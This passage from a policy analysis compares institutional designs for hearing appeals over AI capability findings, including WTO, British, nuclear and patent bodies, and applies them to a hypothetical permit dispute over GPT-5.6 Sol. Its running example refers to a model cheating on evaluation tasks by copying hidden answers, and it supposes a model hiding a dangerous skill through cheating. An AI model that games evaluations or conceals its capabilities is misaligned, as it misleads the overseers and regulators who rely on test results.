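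A Commerce Secretary who lost before an AI tribunal could likewise publish a new threshold or testing method and restrict the next model under it. The Secretary may have good reasons to do so, because setting thresholds is a policy decision. But a developer that won on the facts and was then restricted under a rewritten rule would probably conclude that the tribunal was pointless.

### The Appellate Body

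The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) had much stronger formal powers. It consisted of seven trade-law specialists, three of whom heard each case, and their ruling took effect unless every member country, including the winner, opposed it. Filling a vacancy required every country's agreement. From 2017 the United States refused to agree, under presidents of both parties, and in December 2019 the body was left with too few members to hear new appeals.

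The US Trade Representative's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) complains that the body often missed its 90-day deadline, let members finish cases after their terms had ended, re-examined facts when it had authority only over law, and treated its own past rulings as binding. The report also denies that Americans have any democratic duty to follow "a rule imposed by three individuals sitting in Geneva" without Congress's approval.

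The most bitter dispute was over a calculation called zeroing. When the Commerce Department checks whether a foreign company is selling goods in America below their fair price, it can treat every sale above that price as if it were made at that price. Suppose a company makes one sale at $10 below the fair price and another at $10 above. Averaging the two finds no underpricing, but zeroing finds $10 of it, on which the department can impose a duty. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against the practice. The American report calls zeroing common sense and says no WTO agreement forbids it, while opponents point to the requirement of a "fair comparison" between prices. METR's choice of how to score cheating attempts raises the same kind of problem, because a little-known counting rule determines who wins.

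Defenders of the Appellate Body replied that appeals had become larger and more complex, that the American refusal to fill seats left fewer people to decide them, and that following earlier rulings gave countries the predictability WTO rules promise. A statement on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog (2020) called the American report "sophomoric" and said the United States was itself the chronic rule-breaker because it had lost more cases than any other country. That record is weak evidence of rule-breaking, because other countries have also sued the United States very often and complainants win most WTO cases. The American complaint about missed deadlines was largely correct, but disabling the body was an extreme response.

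A country that loses a WTO dispute at the first stage can now stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports 25 of these appeals "into the void", including some the United States made after losing cases over its steel and aluminum tariffs. On November 24, 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the vacancies on the appeals body, and the United States blocked the proposal for the 102nd time, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

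Other WTO members have agreed to let arbitrators hear appeals between them as a substitute for the Appellate Body. By March 2026, 61 members had joined this arrangement, and the United States has not. The arrangement had completed only two appeals, but WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* quotes the director-general arguing that its main value is the members' promise not to block rulings by appealing to a body that can no longer hear cases.

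A US president who disliked an AI tribunal could do much the same by leaving its seats empty. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, had too few members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022. Congress could guard against this by sending cases to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., whenever the tribunal cannot sit. Settling the scoring rule before any case reaches the tribunal would also reduce the chance of a revolt.

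### Who besides the developer would be heard?

An AI tribunal would anger people by erring in either direction. If it wrongly upheld a restriction, a developer could lose billions of dollars and its customers could lose a product they had built their businesses on. If it wrongly lifted one, people who had warned of a catastrophe would think the tribunal had put their lives at risk. They are a larger group than the developer and its customers, they are harder to identify, and they may never get a hearing.

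Federal courts hear only people whom a decision has concretely injured. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously turned away doctors who thought the FDA had made an abortion drug too easy to obtain, because they neither prescribed nor used it. A safety group objecting to a model's release would probably face the same obstacle. If the Secretary never issued an order, courts usually could not review that choice, because *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) established a presumption against reviewing an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

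A tribunal inside an agency could be as open to challengers as the patent board, because the constitutional limits on who can bring a case apply only to courts. Under the Atomic Energy Act, people whose interests a nuclear license may affect can ask for a hearing on it. Congress could give safety groups, customers and rival developers a similar right in AI cases, but they might still be unable to appeal the tribunal's rulings in court. Consumer Watchdog, a nonprofit, challenged a stem cell patent at the patent office and lost, and in 2014 the Federal Circuit dismissed its appeal because the patent had not injured it.

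More parties would mean more delay, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act allows 30 days for the whole hearing. A workable rule might give outsiders a week to file written arguments and require the tribunal to answer the important ones in its decision. Secrecy would hurt acceptance most here, because outsiders could not say much about evidence they were not allowed to see. The tribunal would also have to take their arguments seriously. Lind's students valued a hearing even when it could not change the outcome, but they took part in only one experiment. A safety group that lost every case would soon notice if its arguments made no difference.

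### Whom do Americans trust?

Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the share of adults with little or no confidence in government and companies on AI.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
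| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Most Americans distrust both of the likely opponents in an AI appeal, which is a good reason to have an independent body decide it. But in a survey from February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

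The reversal between the parties probably reflects the change of president in January 2025. An expert board inside the Commerce Department might have the same problem, because under *Arthrex* a political appointee would have the last word. Many people's trust in its rulings could then depend on whether their party held the White House.

Public Citizen, a consumer group, lists a 2025 poll in which 72% of adults wanted independent experts to test AI products for safety. But people who want experts to run the tests may still want a judge to resolve disputes over whether a company may sell a model.

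Pollsters do not seem to have asked the public who should hear appeals over AI capability findings. Gallup reported in December 2024 that only 35% of Americans had confidence in the judicial system, the lowest figure it had recorded. Judges would therefore have little public goodwill when they heard an AI case, though they would at least be familiar. A new tribunal would have to earn public trust while hearing disputes that few people could follow, and it might have to issue an unpopular ruling before it had earned that trust.

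## How would mixed arrangements handle the same AI dispute?

Congress could model an AI tribunal on existing bodies. Several put lawyers and technical specialists on the same bench, and others keep ordinary judges but steer one kind of case toward a few of them.

### Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal

The Competition Appeal Tribunal hears challenges to decisions by Britain's competition authority and several other regulators. Each panel has a legally trained chair and two "ordinary members", who may be economists, accountants or business people. All three vote. The losing side needs permission to go to the Court of Appeal, and it can argue only that the tribunal got the law or the size of a penalty wrong.

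According to the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/2026* (2026), the Lord Chancellor appoints some chairs on the recommendation of a judicial appointments commission, and others are High Court judges whom senior judges assign to the tribunal. The business secretary appoints the ordinary members for eight years, after an open competition. The tribunal also reviews some of the business secretary's merger decisions, so a business secretary may have appointed two of the three panel members hearing a challenge to such a decision.

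At least 14 of the 38 ordinary members are solicitors, barristers or law professors, although other professions could fill those seats. Many members have also finished a career in the field. Michael Cutting, for example, practiced competition law at one firm for 30 years and stopped in 2018. Such people know the subject and no longer have clients in it. An AI tribunal could not recruit that way, because frontier AI evaluation is only a few years old and nearly everyone in it is still working. The pay, £400 a day for an ordinary member, would not attract them either.

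In the year to March 2026 the tribunal issued 90 judgments, 25 of them on the main issues in a case, and it carried 268 cases into the next year. Most of its work is collective lawsuits, in which one person sues a company on behalf of a large group. These lead to long trials, and the tribunal has only two physical courtrooms. If Congress gave an AI tribunal other subjects to keep its members busy, urgent appeals could have to compete with that kind of work.

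The tribunal can still move quickly when necessary. In May 2023, Microsoft challenged the decision to block its purchase of the game company Activision Blizzard, and the tribunal scheduled the hearing for late July. Microsoft restructured the deal before the hearing.

Disputes can take years to resolve even when appeals are limited to points of law. In 2017 the tribunal refused to let Walter Merricks sue Mastercard on behalf of about 46 million consumers. The dispute over which legal test he had to meet lasted until the Supreme Court ruled for him in December 2020, and the tribunal gave its judgment approving a settlement in 2025.

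Parliament has also been wary of letting the tribunal's experts, who include economists, decide matters afresh. They may do so when a company appeals a finding that it broke competition law. On mergers, they apply much the same limited review as an ordinary court, considering mainly whether the regulator acted reasonably. Parliament moved most telecommunications appeals to this limited standard in 2017 and chose it again for most decisions under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. That act lets the competition authority designate technology companies for extra duties, which is the closest British equivalent of classifying a model as over a capability threshold.

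### Nuclear licensing boards

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses three-member boards to hear objections to nuclear licenses. Under a 1962 law, one member must be qualified to run hearings and the other two must have technical or other suitable qualifications. In practice, a lawyer usually sits with two scientists or engineers. The losing side can ask the commission's five presidentially appointed members to review the decision, and can then go to a federal appeals court.

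One of their cases depended on a numerical threshold. In 1997 a group of power companies called Private Fuel Storage applied to keep spent nuclear fuel on a reservation in Utah. F-16 fighters flew over the valley on their way to a training range, and the state argued that one might crash into the site. The board asked the commissioners how large a risk the rules allowed, and in 2001 they set the limit at one chance in a million per year.

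The companies' estimate was under the limit only because they assumed that most pilots in trouble would steer away from the site before ejecting. In March 2003 the board rejected that assumption and put the chance of a crash at about four in a million. The companies then argued that few crashes would break open a storage cask. In 2005 the board accepted this argument by two votes to one, with one of its two technical members dissenting.

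This is a good model for dividing the work in an AI appeal. The commissioners, who answer to a president, set the tolerable risk, and the board determined whether the site was under it. A judge without technical training might have accepted the assumption about pilots, which affected the result much as METR's treatment of cheating affects GPT-5.6 Sol's score. But the two technical members still disagreed at the end. The agency did not issue the license until February 2006, more than eight years after the application, and the companies never built the site. The aircraft dispute was one of many, so the board was not responsible for the whole delay.

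The boards also depend on the agency they judge. In 2010 a board ruled that the Energy Department could not withdraw its application for a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, which the Obama administration wanted to abandon. The commissioners split 2–2 on whether to overturn the ruling. They left it standing but told the board to wrap up its work because money was running out, and the board suspended the case. A Commerce Secretary could stop an AI board's work in the same way, without overruling it.

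### Technical judges in European patent courts

*Judging Patents* (Kumar 2021) describes two ways of putting technically trained judges on a patent case. Germany's Federal Patent Court mixes them with legally trained judges, and the technical judges hear only cases in their own field. Switzerland mainly uses part-time technical judges who also work as patent attorneys, and pays them by the case.

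A German panel deciding whether to cancel a patent has five judges, three of them technical. The technical judges hold permanent posts, which protects them from pressure by clients, but most used to be examiners at the patent office whose work they review. The panel often takes about two years to rule. Separate courts, without technical judges, decide whether a rival has infringed the patent, and they usually finish first. A company can therefore be forced to stop selling a product because of a patent that the panel later cancels. Appeals to an expert panel on AI could create the same problem if a restriction stayed in force during the review.

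The Unified Patent Court, which opened in June 2023 and now covers 18 EU countries, works faster and aims to hold the final hearing within about a year. A local panel starts with three legal judges and can add a technical judge whose field matches the invention, drawn from a pool. Appeals on a patent's validity go to three legal judges and two technical ones. The member states' representatives appoint the judges for renewable six-year terms. Most of the technical judges are part-time, and many work as patent attorneys, so the court has to check for conflicts in each case.

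The Unified Patent Court can grant temporary orders much sooner. On the day it opened, 10x Genomics asked the court's Munich division to stop a rival, NanoString, from selling equipment that detects molecules inside cells. A panel with a technical judge granted the order 110 days later. NanoString later filed for bankruptcy, after also losing a jury trial to 10x in the United States. In February 2024, three weeks after the filing, the appeal judges, including two technical ones, lifted the order because they thought the patent was probably invalid.

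### Price controls and a borrowed bench

Congress has also created a specialized court staffed by generalist judges. In 1971 President Nixon froze wages and prices, and Congress gave a new Temporary Emergency Court of Appeals exclusive jurisdiction over appeals from district court rulings on the controls. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Temporary Emergency Court of Appeals, 1971-1992*, the Chief Justice staffed it with district and appeals judges who served part-time for indefinite terms. Nine of them attended its first meeting in February 1972, two months after Congress passed the law.

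Borrowing judges is far quicker than appointing new ones, and it avoids the vacancies that disabled the World Trade Organization's appeals body. Borrowed judges also keep their ordinary cases, so it does no harm if there are few AI appeals. But one person chooses them all, as with the surveillance court, and the design does not give them technical knowledge.

The main fault of the Temporary Emergency Court of Appeals was that it outlived its purpose. The law behind the wage and price controls expired in 1974. By then Congress had given the court disputes over oil allocation and energy prices, and it later added natural gas. President Reagan ended oil price controls in 1981, but the court kept hearing leftover disputes. In 1990 the Federal Courts Study Committee, which Congress had set up to review the judiciary, recommended abolishing the court because it had so few cases. Congress did so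 in 1992, a year for which the online case archive Hall Approved lists seven of the court's opinions.

Seven opinions a year is more than the five appeals that an AI court might hear. The committee also opposed a single court for all appeals against federal agencies because it thought such a court would be too large to run well. That court would have received about 3,000 cases a year directly from agencies, plus several times as many through the district courts. An AI court that also heard a few related subjects would fall between these extremes, but Congress would have to guess its caseload in advance. *Specialized Courts in Administrative Law* (1991) notes that specialized courts can decide cases quickly because of their expertise and limited caseload, but that outside events can swing their workload. Social Security disability cases, for example, rose sharply in the early 1980s and then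 fell.

### The patent pilot program

The United States has also tried giving ordinary judges more cases of one kind without taking away their other cases. In January 2011, Congress passed the ten-year patent pilot program, which Diane Wood welcomed. Judges in the fourteen participating district courts could volunteer as designated patent judges, and a colleague who drew a patent case could decline it, which sent the case to one of the volunteers. Kumar reports that the House bill also included money for training judges and hiring law clerks with technical backgrounds, but Congress cut it. The program therefore tested the effect of judges' interest and repeated experience with patent cases, but not of technical training.

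*Judicial Experience and the Efficiency and Accuracy of Patent Adjudication* (Kesan and Ball, 2011) studied district judges with different amounts of patent experience and found a "real but moderate case" for a specialized patent trial court.

More than 100 judges took part and oversaw thousands of cases. The Federal Judicial Center found that pilot cases were more likely to settle, were less likely to be appealed, and reached trial an average of 15% faster, according to MLex, a legal news service. The Federal Circuit reversed pilot judges about as often as other judges. Congress let the program end in 2021.

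Halfway through the pilot, Semet (2019), in *Specialized Trial Courts in Patent Litigation*, also found that pilot judges did no better on appeal, even after she accounted for the legal issues, the stage of the case and the judge's experience. She examined patent cases filed between September 2011 and September 2016, including several hundred in which the Federal Circuit ruled on a substantive question of patent law. Only experience sitting temporarily on the Federal Circuit seemed to help, and only in certain instances. Those judges may have learned more patent law there, or just what the appeals judges wanted to see.

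Semet warns that selection effects make firm conclusions risky. Judges chose whether to join the pilot and whether to keep a case, and the parties chose whether to settle or appeal. If the pilot judges settled the easy disputes, the appeals that reached the Federal Circuit would have been harder than average, and an equal reversal rate would be a sign of better judging. Still, the equal rate is consistent with Miller and Curry's finding that years on the Federal Circuit made no measurable difference to judges' votes.

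For AI, a volunteer program in the federal district court in Washington would be cheap and might save some time. But three volunteers sharing five cases a year would have fewer than two each, so they would gain little from repetition. Congress would do better to include the part it cut from the patent bill. Kumar proposes hiring magistrate judges with technical backgrounds for courts with many patent cases. Magistrate judges help district judges by managing cases and recommending findings. One with a degree in statistics could work on contested AI orders and other technical cases. The court's own judges appoint magistrate judges, so the Commerce Secretary would have no say in the choice.

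### One appeal, five designs

Suppose the Commerce Department decides that GPT-5.6 Sol needs a permit under the 40-hour law. The department relies on the 71-hour figure, which excludes the cheating attempts, and mentions the other figures. OpenAI appeals and argues for METR's standard method, which gives 11.3 hours. The statute has no rule for scoring cheating. The courts in this comparison all review the department's file under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, while the mixed tribunal and the expert panel decide the technical question afresh. The permit requirement stays in force during the appeal.

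**One generalist court** would probably uphold the choice of 71 hours if the department had presented it as the cautious option, but might send the matter back if the department had called it the most accurate figure. A ruling within sixty days would be fast. In Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon, the D.C. Circuit took more than five months to reach a decision after refusing to pause the exclusion.

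**A neutral technical adviser** could show the same judge why leaving out the cheating attempts makes the result so uncertain. The judge might then ask why the department had not rerun the affected tasks with clearer instructions. The department would still choose the scoring rule, but it would need a better reason. A standing list of vetted advisers, like the surveillance court's list of advocates, might limit the delay to about a month. The judge might also defer to the adviser on the outcome, as judges usually do with court-appointed experts.

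**A mixed tribunal** might consist of a lawyer, a statistician and a former evaluator. In the United States it could not be an ordinary federal court, because those judges must have life tenure. Congress could model it on the Tax Court, whose judges the president nominates and the Senate confirms for 15-year terms. Senate confirmation would probably avoid the problem in *Arthrex*. The tribunal could order the rerun itself. If the new result was clearly under 40 hours, OpenAI would win without anyone having to decide how to treat cheating.

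If the rerun did not settle the dispute, the three members would have to choose a scoring rule, which would also determine how much risk to accept. The losing side would then appeal over whether a model that copied a hidden answer did "complete" the task. That is a question of statutory meaning, so the appeals court could decide it without deferring to the tribunal. Generalist judges would have the last word on the most important technical choice in the case, even though Congress had limited appeals to points of law.

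**A standing specialized court** of three life-tenured judges would use the same deferential test as the generalist court. Judges with technical training would probably apply it more strictly, if Miller and Curry's results carry over from patents. Their rulings would also set precedent. If they held that the department must count cheating as failure, every later developer could rely on that ruling, including one whose model had hidden a dangerous skill by cheating. No other court would hear such cases, so none could disagree.

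**A binding expert panel** would consider only whether the horizon exceeds 40 hours. If the statute already set a scoring rule, the panel could check the test logs, time a few more people on the long tasks, rerun part of the test and answer. Otherwise it would have to choose a rule itself or reply that nobody can tell, in which case the burden of proof would decide the case. If the Secretary appointed the members, under *Braidwood* their answer could bind OpenAI but not the department.

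The times in the table are estimates based on the speed of the bodies described above and on the recent Anthropic case. They run from the filing of the appeal to the first ruling.

| Design | Who settles the scoring rule | Time to first ruling | What the public sees | Who appoints the deciders | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generalist court | The department, if it gives adequate reasons | 2 to 6 months | Published opinion and a redacted file | President and Senate, for life | The judge upholds a poor test with a good explanation |
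| Generalist court with a technical adviser | The department, after closer questioning | 3 to 7 months | The same, plus the adviser's report if the judge requires one | President and Senate choose the judge, who chooses the adviser | The adviser decides the case in practice |
| Mixed tribunal, appeal on law only | The tribunal, unless an appeals court reads the statute differently | 3 to 4 months | Published decision with technical reasons and any dissent | President and Senate, for fixed terms | Members set the country's tolerance for risk, or too few neutral experts will serve |
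| Standing specialized court | The department at first, then increasingly the court's precedents | 2 to 3 months | Published opinion that few outsiders can follow | President and Senate, for life | One side captures the appointments, or the cases dry up |
| Binding expert panel | The statute, or else the panel | 1 to 2 months | A short answer with reasons, but not the test questions | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary overrules or replaces the panel, or it cannot give an answer |

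The estimates for the specialized court and the panel are the least certain, since no American court has worked full-time on a handful of urgent technical cases a year. The aspartame board took eight months from its hearing to its decision. A panel on AI would need a statutory deadline to decide faster.

### Ruling before the order expires

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer that used the full timetable would sue on day 40, and the first final order would lapse on day 130. A ruling would have to come within 90 days of the suit to affect that order. The expert panel and the specialized court would usually rule in time, but the mixed tribunal would do so only at its fastest. A generalist court that took six months would rule on day 220, as a first full-length renewal was running out. If the court had an adviser and took seven months, it would rule during a second renewal.

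Replacing the Secretary's own hearing with one of these bodies would be harder, because the bill allows only 30 days for that hearing. California's medical reviewers decide much faster than that, but on much simpler cases. The nuclear boards and the patent courts have never decided a contested technical case that quickly. A mixed tribunal could probably meet the deadline only if the department had published its methods and handed over the test logs on the first day.

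A permit law like the 40-hour example is different because its requirement has no expiry date. Every month of delay hurts the developer, and a department that expected to lose would have little reason to hurry. If the department finds that a model is under the line, delay leaves a possibly dangerous model in use. A temporary ruling would matter a lot in either case. Technical members would be most useful at that stage, when there is no time to teach a judge the subject, but the NanoString order shows that a fast ruling from a technical bench can also do damage.

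Models change faster than any of these bodies could rule. In the five months after METR published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2 Astra, or roughly one new flagship every ten weeks. If the frontier time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a horizon of 40 hours on the day of filing would grow to about 59 hours after two months, 86 after four and 127 after six. Even the expert panel might not answer until the developer was preparing to withdraw the model.

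A slower ruling can help more with the next model. A court's holding that the department must announce its scoring rule before it tests a model would apply to both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A panel's finding that Sol's horizon is under 40 hours would give OpenAI almost no help in predicting the result for Astra, which needs its own test. A mixed tribunal could issue either kind of ruling, provided that it explained its choice of rule separately from its reading of the test data.
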